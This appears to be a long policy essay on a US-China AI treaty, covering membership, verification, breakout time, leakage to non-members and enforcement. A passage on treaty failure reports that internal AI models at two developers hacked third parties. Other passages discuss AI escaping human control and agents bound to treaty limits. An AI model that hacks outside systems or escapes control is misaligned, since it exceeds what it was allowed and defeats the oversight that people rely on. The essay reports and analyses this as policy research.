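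Gilligan argues that this trade-off between membership and depth comes from assuming that every member must follow the same policy. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave each industrialised country its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that lists which states to invite and sets a separate obligation for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining continues with a new proposal. Once all accept, the treaty must still be self-enforcing. A reluctant state in this model can accept a weak obligation without weakening anyone else's, so excluding it only loses whatever restraint it would have shown. Where obligations can differ in this way, Gilligan recommends inviting many states from the start.

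An AI treaty would contain some rules that must be nearly uniform and others that can vary by state. A training ceiling has to be nearly the same everywhere, because developers would move to the member with the highest ceiling and the danger from their models would cross borders. For this rule, the trade-off that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe seems real. Chip quotas, budget contributions and shares of the benefits can differ from state to state. Founding members could therefore admit more states sooner by being strict about the ceiling and generous about nearly everything else.

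The voting rule matters as much as the order of admission. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021) tested the sequential argument on the GATT trade agreement and its successor, the World Trade Organization, which both work by consensus. Each increased trade the most when it had the fewest members. This fits the argument, because consensus gives every newcomer a veto, but later members may also have had less trade to gain. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, newcomers would have no vote, so they could not loosen the limits, but they might be less willing to join.

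### When one outsider could cause a catastrophe

In all these models, harm builds up gradually. If one country in ten keeps polluting, the other nine still get most of the benefit of their own cuts. In trade, an outsider with high tariffs doesn't cancel what the members gain by trading with each other. But if a single AI developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe, nine states might gain nothing from restraint while the tenth carried on.

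Suppose that five states can build superintelligence. Each loses 7 by holding back, as before. Each gains 20 if all five hold back, but nothing if even one goes ahead. Each state therefore gets 13 if all five join the treaty, but if only four join, each member gets −7. The smallest group that gains from a treaty is now all five, and a treaty between two of them would leave both worse off than no treaty.

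However, the temptation to stay out also disappears. A state that refuses to join saves 7 and loses 20. Every state wants to hold back if it is confident that the others will, so Barrett's limit of three members no longer applies. Schelling distinguishes problems like this one, in which a good outcome is self-enforcing once everyone expects it, from those that require coercion or an enforceable contract. The states could still race if each expects the others to. They would most need reliable information about what the others are doing.

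This happier result holds only if governments believe in the danger. Suppose a government values building superintelligence first at 100 and losing control at a loss of 500. If it puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, going ahead has an expected value of 90 − 50 = 40, well above the 13 it would get from universal restraint. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, the expected value is 80 − 100 = −20. Experts often disagree by this much, and here that difference would decide whether the state joined. A sceptical government is also worse than an ordinary free rider, because the others' restraint makes the race easier for it to win.

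The case for a small treaty, then, is mainly that it could be enough for the next few years. If only the United States and China could build a dangerous system in that time, a treaty between them would include every state that mattered. Scher and colleagues estimate that others would catch up within a couple of years, and more states would then have to join for anyone to be safe. The possibility of catastrophe therefore makes it more urgent to begin with the leaders, but it also means that the founders, unlike Barrett's three polluters, can't leave capable outsiders alone.

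### Letting every state help write the rules

Founding states that need the rest of the world to join within two years must consider what would make other states refuse. Guerreschi (2025) argues in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that states will not comply with extremely strict bans and oversight unless they helped to define them. His coalition of nongovernmental organisations is named after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. He adds that if the United States and China wrote the treaty alone, nobody else could judge their progress until they published a text.

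He proposes that governments hold a constituent assembly, a meeting with the authority to write a founding document, as the American states did in 1787. The United States, China and other powerful states would get more decision-making power than the rest and a larger share of AI's benefits. This presumably means weighted votes, and the weights would matter a great deal. If decisions needed two thirds of the votes and the two superpowers held 20 percent each, they could block a decision only by voting together. With 35 percent each, either could block any decision alone, and the other states would have little more influence over the assembly than over a council of two.

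The US Constitutional Convention of 1787 took about four months, which is encouraging, but the states involved had just fought a war together, and each had one vote. Not every state took part. Rhode Island sent no delegates, and once nine of the thirteen states had ratified the constitution, it took effect among those nine. Similarly, nearly every country could help write an AI treaty, and it could enter into force once the United States, China and a modest number of others had ratified it.

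The models described above don't cover Guerreschi's claim about acceptance, because they assume that a state compares what it would get by joining with what it would get by staying out and doesn't care who wrote the rules. Schelling knew that this was a simplification, and observed that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, while one who obeys a league rule does not. How people arrive at a choice can therefore change what it is worth to them, but Schelling did not pursue the point. Guerreschi offers no evidence that who wrote the rules would be decisive for AI, and states often join treaties that others wrote. Still, few treaties require a state to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres and give up a technology that others already have, so past willingness may be a poor guide to whether states would join an AI treaty.

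His coalition has since moved toward starting with the United States and China. In a later appeal for funding, Guerreschi writes that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter without those two, and that neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping is likely to accept a treaty led by others. The coalition now hopes to persuade Trump to lead the effort jointly with Xi. The two positions are compatible if the superpowers are willing to call the assembly and then let others take part.

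The philosopher William MacAskill, in a note for Forethought, proposes a convention that would meet later and for a much shorter time. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI was about to accelerate technological progress dramatically. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and host the convention during the pause. Any country that also verifiably paused, and didn't steal model weights or take other aggressive steps, could send delegates. They would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and other matters that existing law hardly covers.

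This would open the discussion to many states, but MacAskill expects the United States would still make the final decisions. He compares the plan to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he describes as almost wholly American in its wording. He considered giving other countries more power but rejected the idea as much less politically feasible. If Guerreschi is right about what makes states accept strict rules, a right to comment may not be enough to get them to agree.

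The main attraction is timing, because governments would see the danger more clearly by then and could use advanced AI to help them negotiate. A one-month pause would also do the United States little harm if its lead was longer than a month. MacAskill argues that even the leader would have reason to stop, since a pause could reduce the risk of theft, interrupted chip supplies or even a pre-emptive attack.

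But a month is short for agreeing on so much. MacAskill suggests that the convention could extend the pause, and that countries would do much of the drafting beforehand. He concedes that the plan helps mainly if progress speeds up over months or a few years, since a change within days would leave no time to meet. The panel could also declare too early that the threshold had been reached, or wait for a sudden acceleration that never came while dangers accumulated gradually. Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty has a similar problem with its trigger, but its members would at least have agreed beforehand on what to do, whereas countries under MacAskill's plan would have agreed only to pause and negotiate.

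Nearly every state already belongs to the United Nations, so negotiating there wouldn't require a new assembly. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) recommend using the UN for some purposes and smaller groups for tasks that require shared values, particular technical abilities or speed. They expect binding treaties to be out of reach for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They also warn that states unhappy with one institution may set up a rival, a particular danger between the United States and China, and they think Britain was right to invite China to its 2023 AI safety summit.

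The usual objection to negotiating through the UN is that it is slow. If each of twenty states had a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, all twenty would accept it only about 12 percent of the time. However, if two rivals each had a 30 percent chance, both would accept it only 9 percent of the time. A small negotiation isn't necessarily quick if its members are the states that trust each other least.

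UN members can also avoid needing unanimity by putting a treaty to a vote, but a majority can't make the states that matter most join. In 2017, 122 states voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the states that have them has joined. The ban was strict and took only a few months of formal negotiation, but it restrained no existing arsenal. A UN vote on AI could end the same way if the United States and China stayed out. If those two were already negotiating limits with each other, a UN conference could work at the same time on matters that affect everyone else, such as the terms for joining, the choice of inspectors and the sharing of benefits. Other states would then help write the treaty without delaying the first limits until all of them agree.

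## Would the member states keep to the treaty?

A treaty between the United States and China could fail in three ways. A government might withdraw openly, stay in and cheat secretly, or try to comply but fail to control its own companies or their AI systems. Inspections help mainly against secret cheating, so the other two failures need other remedies.

### Withdrawal, cheating and loss of control

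A state that withdraws openly gives the others some warning, and how much depends on the treaty's notice period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) places a notice period of four months at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so most require longer. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far also took about four months. Under a four-month notice period, a state that already had the chips could announce its withdrawal, start building, and have a large new site ready when its obligations ended. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large clusters. A government that had decided to race might ignore both rules, but the other states would at least know what it was doing.

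Secret cheating is more dangerous because the other members go on restraining themselves. They lose time as well as the benefit of the treaty.

The third failure can happen without bad intentions from any government. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. If an AI system or a company broke a treaty limit in a similar way, the other side would have to work out whether the government had ordered it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest judging by who reports the breach. A host government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so the other side could take a prompt report as a sign that the government wasn't involved, and suspect it of involvement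 if it stayed silent.

Governments have some control over their developers. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration created a secret licensing system for frontier models in 2026 and kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. But a limit on training applies before release, and supervising everything a company does at that stage is harder than stopping a release.

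*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey instructions unless an instruction would violate a designated treaty. This could stop agents from exploiting loopholes, whether or not a government ordered them to. However, developers would have to make agents follow a legal text reliably, which is close to the problem of control that the treaty exists to address.

### Catching a breach in time

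Members can answer secret cheating only if they find it early enough. The condition for this is:

*detection time + response time < breakout time*

Breakout time is how long a cheating state needs to gain a decisive capability. Response time is the time from the first solid evidence of cheating to an effective response, such as another member restarting its own programme.

Suppose a cheater needs 12 months to break out, and the other side needs 4 months to detect the breach and 3 more to respond. The response takes effect after 7 months, 5 months before the cheater breaks out. If breakout time falls to 6 months, the cheater has its decisive capability a month before the response takes effect. The treaty then no longer protects the other side, even though its text and inspectors haven't changed. To satisfy the condition again, the members would have to cut more than a month from detection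 or response.

Three months may be optimistic for a response. Early evidence is usually ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues list steps a state could take before treating a suspicion as a violation: asking for clarification, conducting a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, and requesting a temporary pause at the suspected site. Each step reduces the risk of a false accusation but uses up part of the breakout time.

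Breakout time can also shrink while the treaty is in force. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In his main example, a leader and a follower six months behind both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. It needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about four fifths of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and it has little left to copy once it has nearly caught up. But the example assumes that compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if the follower waits a year before cheating, and to 5.7 months if it waits two. If detection and response take 7 months, the treaty would meet the condition after one year but not after two.

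These numbers come from a scenario and aren't estimates of what China or the United States could do. Catching up may also not be decisive. In the same example, the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it waits out the full 36-month pause and the follower overtakes it in the meantime. Gan therefore treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it before either side reached that level. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain less by cheating, and the treaty would be safer than the 5.7-month figure suggests.

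The members could also slow the decline in breakout time. In the model, it shrinks because both sides keep adding compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its council cap chip production, though better algorithms would still shorten breakout time.

### Why later punishment deters little

Most treaties rely on punishment after the fact. Suppose a state gains 10 a year from a trade agreement while everyone complies. If it cheats, it gains 15 in the first year, then 4 a year once its partners retaliate. Over five years it would gain 50 by complying and 15 + 16 = 31 by cheating, so the threat of retaliation is enough to deter cheating.

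The calculation changes if cheating gives the state a permanent advantage. Its partners may still want to retaliate after the first year, but they can no longer hurt it, so it gets 15 every year, or 75 over the same period. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that an uncontrolled race would end with one side in a secure and dominant position. Even severe sanctions would deter very little if they began only after that point.

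The deterrent therefore has to be the chance of being caught before breakout. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and the country it deceives gets 0.6. If the other side catches the cheater in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. It has good reason to restart, since 1.0 is better than 0.6. With a probability *p* of timely detection, cheating is worth

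1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

This equals 2.5 when *p* is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of being caught in time would therefore be enough to deter cheating, much less than the near-certainty that critics of arms control sometimes demand.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 3.2, though, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values behind it. If a government valued dominance at 10, the chance of detection would have to be 83 percent. A one-in-three chance may be enough to make compliance rational, but it is poor protection against a government that miscalculates and cheats anyway, because the cheating would succeed about two times in three.

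What happens to existing chips affects both how long a member would need to break out of the treaty and how long the others would need to respond. Under some agreements, members would keep their data centres and accept checks on how they use them. Any member could then abandon the treaty suddenly, which may make it look unstable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that the first state to defect may gain less from it, presumably because the others could restart just as suddenly. Disabling chips would lengthen both the breakout and the response, so it helps most if the defector has more to rebuild than the state responding.

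### Which verification methods are ready

Verification has to establish that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state has no large amount of undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, since a cheating state would exploit that part.

Checks on compliance would naturally start with chip supply records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips would be a small share of the total, but an owner who gathered them all would have enough for ten of the 100,000-chip runs discussed earlier. New chips are easier to follow from the factory, and governments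 could halt production at any plant whose output inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible today, but they leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles, and someone would still have to build the system.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators can mostly find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, chiefly with satellites, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They can't rule out that a state has hidden a larger site, although they think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But in about a month, a thousand H100s could reach the training ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Checking compliance with a ceiling that low depends more on chip records and people than on satellites.

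Inspection needs the least new technology, since inspectors can count chips, seal equipment and check that a site is switched off. This makes a complete shutdown the easiest rule to verify, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort if other checks leave doubts. It is much harder to verify that a working data centre is doing only what its owner declared, because a chip looks the same whether it is running an old model or training a new one. Inspectors might also learn military or commercial secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political problem for some agreements.

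Monitoring how chips are used is supposed to solve both problems, but it isn't ready. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds. Security features inside a chip could record what it computes. Devices on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with the owner's declaration. Sensors could measure power use and show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing, while inspectors had samples of that work rerun on computers both sides trusted. Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data, already exists in some commercial chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat all three kinds until engineers make substantial progress, and older chips might need replacing.

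Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers can split training among many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty must cover even secret military uses. A treaty with narrower rules might need less time. Their plan includes a data centre that both sides have checked and trust, where each could test the other's declarations without seeing the underlying models.

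States can already gather intelligence on each other without permission. This can reveal roughly how much a country is investing in chips and power, but Harack and colleagues consider it of limited use for finding out what computations a state is running. The findings are also difficult to use in public, because an agency that discloses how it knows something may lose the source.

Whistleblower programmes are also close to ready. Baker and colleagues describe them and staff interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, although nobody knows how effective they would be. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. Frontier training has so far needed large teams, which makes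 a report more likely. But colleagues in a secret project don't act independently, and they may be loyal to their government or afraid of it. A whistleblower would need protection, and few governments would protect someone who revealed secrets to a rival.

These methods are more likely to catch a breach when used together. If three of them each had a 30 percent chance of catching it in time, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 66 percent of the time. That is twice the level that deters cheating in Gan's example, but below the 83 percent needed if a government values dominance at 10. A treaty signed in 2026 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, intelligence and whistleblowers, with technical monitoring added later.

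None of this covers research well, because a new training method is an idea and inspectors can't count it as they count chips. Interviews and whistleblowers are the main tools here too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) works on methods for this purpose but warns that someone could misuse them. The danger seems real, since a government that monitors scientists' work for the treaty could use what it learns to suppress unrelated research.

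### Talk, but don't sign

Some critics conclude that governments shouldn't sign an AI treaty at all. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, the week before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, welcomes talks but opposes any formal limits. It warns that a state may leave a treaty or cheat on it, and cites two cases in which the state that kept its word was worse off. Japan left a treaty in the 1930s while its former partners were still planning around the limits, and the Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons, stayed in it and cheated.

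R Street thinks AI is especially open to both dangers. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability, and a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that doesn't. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," it argues. R Street would use the talks to set up crisis channels and develop voluntary norms. It also objects that the Treasury Department led the American side, and fears that finance officials would negotiate binding commitments because these look like results.

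The naval precedent is more mixed than this account suggests. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. A new battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The members agreed to build no battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

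While the treaty held, it worked as intended. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships, and Japan, which had been spending nearly a third of its government budget on the navy, could spend less.

Competition then moved to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have, and it set no limits on the number of submarines or destroyers. Navies began to build cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them only in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The American and Japanese navies also converted some of their unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the Second World War.

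An AI treaty would face the same kind of displacement. If it limited only the size of training runs, developers would put more effort into improving algorithms or getting more out of existing models. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some research for this reason, but as the Washington treaty's members found, it is hard to predict where the effort will go.

Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan started building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old tonnage limit. R Street argues that by then the other navies, after years of compliance, had reorganised around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

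This is partly true, because the promise not to fortify Pacific bases left American forces in the Philippines and Guam more exposed. But the United States had also built fewer cruisers and destroyers than the treaties allowed, and Congress did not authorise building up to the limits until 1934, so much of its weakness came from its own spending choices. R Street also does not consider what would have happened without a treaty. The Japanese naval officers who supported the limits did so partly because they believed Japan would lose an unrestricted building race with the United States. The treaty may have delayed Japan's expansion as much as it constrained American power.

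The naval precedent looks less reassuring because AI could advance faster than warships could be built. Japan gave two years' formal notice and then took four years to build the *Yamato*, so its rivals had time to respond. Members of an AI treaty might have only months. R Street could have given this difference more weight, because it makes a treaty with the same terms as the naval one much more dangerous to rely on.

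The objection about tonnage is weaker. Parameters are a bad unit, but treaty proposals count chips and computing operations, which are physical enough to measure. Tonnage was imperfect too, since it didn't reflect that a carrier would be worth more than a battleship of the same weight. R Street is right that nobody can yet verify detailed rules about what a data centre computes, and Harack and colleagues agree. But it doesn't follow that compliance always looks the same as cheating, since a data centre that has been switched off looks very different from one that is training a model.

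Supporters of a treaty also argue that it doesn't require trust. The Center for American Progress argues that both governments need only understand how much they would lose if AI escaped human control. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party would see such an AI as a threat to its own rule, and that the party probably worries most about an American company releasing one in a hurry. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection is a good reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't show that a mutual pause would fail if each side could verify that the other had paused.

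Gan's example helps to show where the two camps disagree. In it, monitoring good enough for a one-in-three chance of timely detection lowers each side's payoff by about 0.86. A state that signs therefore gets 2.5 − 0.86 = 1.64 if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state gets an average of 0.73 − 0.86 = −0.13. Racing without a treaty gives it 1.0, so signing is better if the state puts the chance that its rival will cheat below 36 percent. If monitoring lowered the payoff by half as much, signing would be better at anything up to 60 percent. Someone who expects China to cheat more often than not would agree with R Street under the first assumption but could sign under the second. Better verification can therefore make signing worthwhile even if nobody's opinion of China improves.

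### Do two parties watch each other better than many?

In a treaty between two rivals, each has only one state to watch and a strong motive to watch it. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear agreements with their own national agencies, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states. Two parties can also respond quickly to a violation, since neither needs a vote before restarting its programme. In a treaty with twenty members, each might leave the expensive work of monitoring to the others. If every member insisted on inspecting every other, there would be 380 inspecting relationships, each with its own risk of leaking secrets. The members of a large treaty would have to hand most of the work to a common inspectorate.

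Two rivals have no neutral party to judge whether one of them is cheating. If American intelligence concluded that China was cheating and China denied it, other governments would have to decide whom to believe, and the United States might be unwilling to reveal its evidence. An independent inspectorate could make a finding of cheating more credible. It could also protect a state from a false accusation by a rival looking for an excuse to leave the treaty.

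Rivals with equal compute may also have less time to detect cheating. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. The US-China compute gap therefore gives inspectors more time, even though China has reason to resent it. A treaty that closed the gap to make its terms fairer would need faster inspections.

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a joint technical body with separate verification by the United States and China. This seems better than choosing one or the other, because the superpowers would keep the checks they trust most and the joint body could provide findings that other states would accept.

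More members would also give inspectors access to more evidence. Chip tracking would depend on the records of companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. American and Chinese companies can also rent computing power in third countries, where inspectors would have no right to enter data centres under a purely bilateral treaty.

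## Could the treaty hold if other states stay outside?

Even if every member kept its promises, developers could continue frontier work in countries that never signed. Whether the treaty survived would depend on how much of that work moved there and what the members could do about it.

### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (one that isn't a party) without that state's consent. The next four articles cover the ways a treaty can still affect a third state. *Article 34*, a scholarly commentary on the provision, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states but adds that it isn't absolute.

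A state outside a treaty takes on an obligation under it only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts in writing. Brazil, for example, could promise to respect a treaty's training ceiling but reject the rest. Brazil and the members would then both have to consent to any change to that promise, unless they had agreed otherwise.

A treaty can give outside states rights more easily than obligations, because the law presumes that a state accepts a benefit, though the state must meet any conditions attached. Forethought's draft treaty would create such a right by offering a share of the profits to countries that stay outside but remain in good standing. The members could later revoke the right unless they had meant it to be irrevocable, so a careful outsider would also want a written commitment that it is.

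A treaty rule can also bind outsiders once it becomes customary law, which happens when states in general follow it because they believe the law requires it. This usually takes years, and a state that objects from the start can normally exempt itself.

The UN Security Council could bind outside states faster, because every UN member has agreed to carry out its binding decisions, including states that would refuse an AI treaty. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. A treaty between the United States and China would remove two likely vetoes, but Russia, Britain or France could still block the resolution.

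Members don't need an outsider's consent to stop trading with it. But under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, an older treaty between a member and an outsider continues to govern their relations. A member that stopped supplying chips to an outsider would therefore still have to meet any obligations to it under the World Trade Organization's agreements. Those agreements have an exception for essential security interests, which the members would probably invoke.

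### How restraint leaks

Economists call it leakage when restraint in one place causes more of the same activity elsewhere. If the members of a climate treaty cut their emissions by 10 units and outsiders' emissions rise by 3 as a result, 30 percent of the cut has leaked, but global emissions still fall by 7 units. With frontier AI, however, the world might be in nearly as much danger as before the treaty if a single capable project moved to a non-member state.

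Few people would have to move to a state outside the treaty for it to be able to build frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a very large compute budget. A treaty that halted frontier training would end many of these people's jobs, and a state outside the treaty with enough chips could offer them new ones.

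To prevent this, Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft that inspectors monitor where former frontier researchers work. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website would also monitor their whereabouts. Paying them to do something else might be less intrusive. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford.

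Model weights are harder to contain than people. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the ceiling in the draft. An outsider with 1,000 H100s would need two to five months to do that much training, depending on the numerical precision used, but could download the finished model in an afternoon. The treaty would limit how much more members could train such a model, but not what outsiders did with it.

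How much outsiders could do with published weights depends on when the treaty begins. If the best open models trailed the best closed ones by six months, outsiders would start with models about as capable as the members' best from six months earlier. Signing a year later would let outsiders start with models a year more advanced. Scher and colleagues warn that people could find better algorithms by using a model able to automate AI research, and members could not control its use in countries outside the treaty.

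### What happens when training needs less compute

Scher and colleagues' figure for the yearly fall in compute needs, a factor of three, comes from a 2024 analysis of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall by a factor of between 5.3 and 1.8.

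Small differences in how fast compute needs fall each year become large within a few years. If needs fall threefold a year, then after three years a fixed ceiling permits models that would have needed 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the ceiling at the start. If needs fell 16-fold a year, the factor would be 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit models that need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, roughly four times the 10²⁷ limit in Forethought's draft.

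The last column below applies these rates to 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Such a cluster would currently need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needs | Fall over three years | Time for 16 H100s to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | About 6-fold | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 4 weeks |
| 5.3-fold | About 150-fold | 5 days |
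| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 4 hours |

To keep monitoring equally strict at the threefold rate, members would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about 0.6 of an H100 within three years. A few high-end gaming cards have that much computing power. Scher and colleagues say monitoring people's own computers would be wrong even if governments could do it.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced compute needs 7.2-fold by itself, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another invention like it could weaken the ceiling before members could lower it.

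These rates describe a period in which laboratories everywhere could do research freely. If the United States and China restricted research, progress would presumably slow a lot, because most frontier research happens in those two countries. But an outsider could still publish a better method, which would also make it easier for a group with hidden chips inside a member state to cheat.

### What members could deny or offer

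The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict non-parties' access to ordinary advanced chips, as well as to AI chips and the equipment to make them. It defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, and non-parties could buy them only if the treaty's Technical Body authorised and tracked the sale. Phones, laptops and many cars use such chips, so this rule could hurt an outsider's economy more than losing AI chips would.

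The founders could not enforce restrictions on chip sales by themselves, because the chip supply depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If those three stayed outside, the treaty would not stop them from selling to anyone. The United States could press them to comply, since its export rules already cover some foreign products made with American technology, but the treaty would then depend on American law and on allies' willingness to obey it. These three economies therefore matter more as early participants than their own AI programmes would suggest.

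Even a complete embargo would work slowly. Chips typically last only a few years, so outsiders' stocks would shrink. Suppose they lost a quarter of their chips each year, while the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year. After three years they would have 42 percent of their chips left, but compute needs would have fallen 27-fold, so those chips could do about 11 times as much as the full stock could at the start. To offset that fall in compute needs, outsiders would have to lose two thirds of their chips every year. An embargo could leave an outsider well behind where it would otherwise have been, but it would not hold its capability constant unless algorithmic progress also slowed.

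Under the draft, states outside the treaty could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would watch for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also withdraw this access and access to AI models. Letting outsiders keep renting chips would reduce their need for their own data centres, but also their reason to join.

States that joined could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and continue to run AI under supervision. They might not get chipmaking equipment, because the council would have to approve each transfer by consensus. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. That fear is reasonable, but the consensus rule means that a country hoping to make its own chips might gain little by joining.

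### What members could threaten

The draft would let members use "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. A member would need credible evidence that a state or other actor was developing superintelligence or was about to, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It could not annex territory or change the regime, and would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop.

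This power is broader than it first appears, because the draft's definitions presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. A state outside the treaty that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, perhaps to have a good system in its own language, could therefore meet part of the test for attacking it, even though it had never agreed to the limit. The council would review each action afterwards, but its consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

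Members would promise not to treat these actions as aggression, but the promise would not bind the state under attack or its allies outside the treaty. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments reject self-defence before an attack or accept it only when the attack is imminent, and training a model would be hard to count as an imminent attack. Members also could not use force to make other states join. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of a threat or use of force that violates the Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure, so a state that joined to escape sanctions would probably be bound.

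The threat would not be credible against every outsider. Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons would be outside a treaty between the United States and China. Past attempts to stop nuclear programmes have also had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran later installed more and better centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

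The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. Most people regard the treaty as a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low. An AI treaty with four such countries outside it would fail if even one of them built a system that nobody could control.

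### How the Montreal Protocol reached every state

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for bringing outsiders into a treaty. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. As the OECD notes, these gases do the same damage wherever they are released, so no country could protect itself by cutting only its own emissions.

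About two dozen states signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. It could therefore start without most countries, but it needed the largest users. When it took effect on 1 January 1989, China and India had not yet joined, and both expected to make many more refrigerators.

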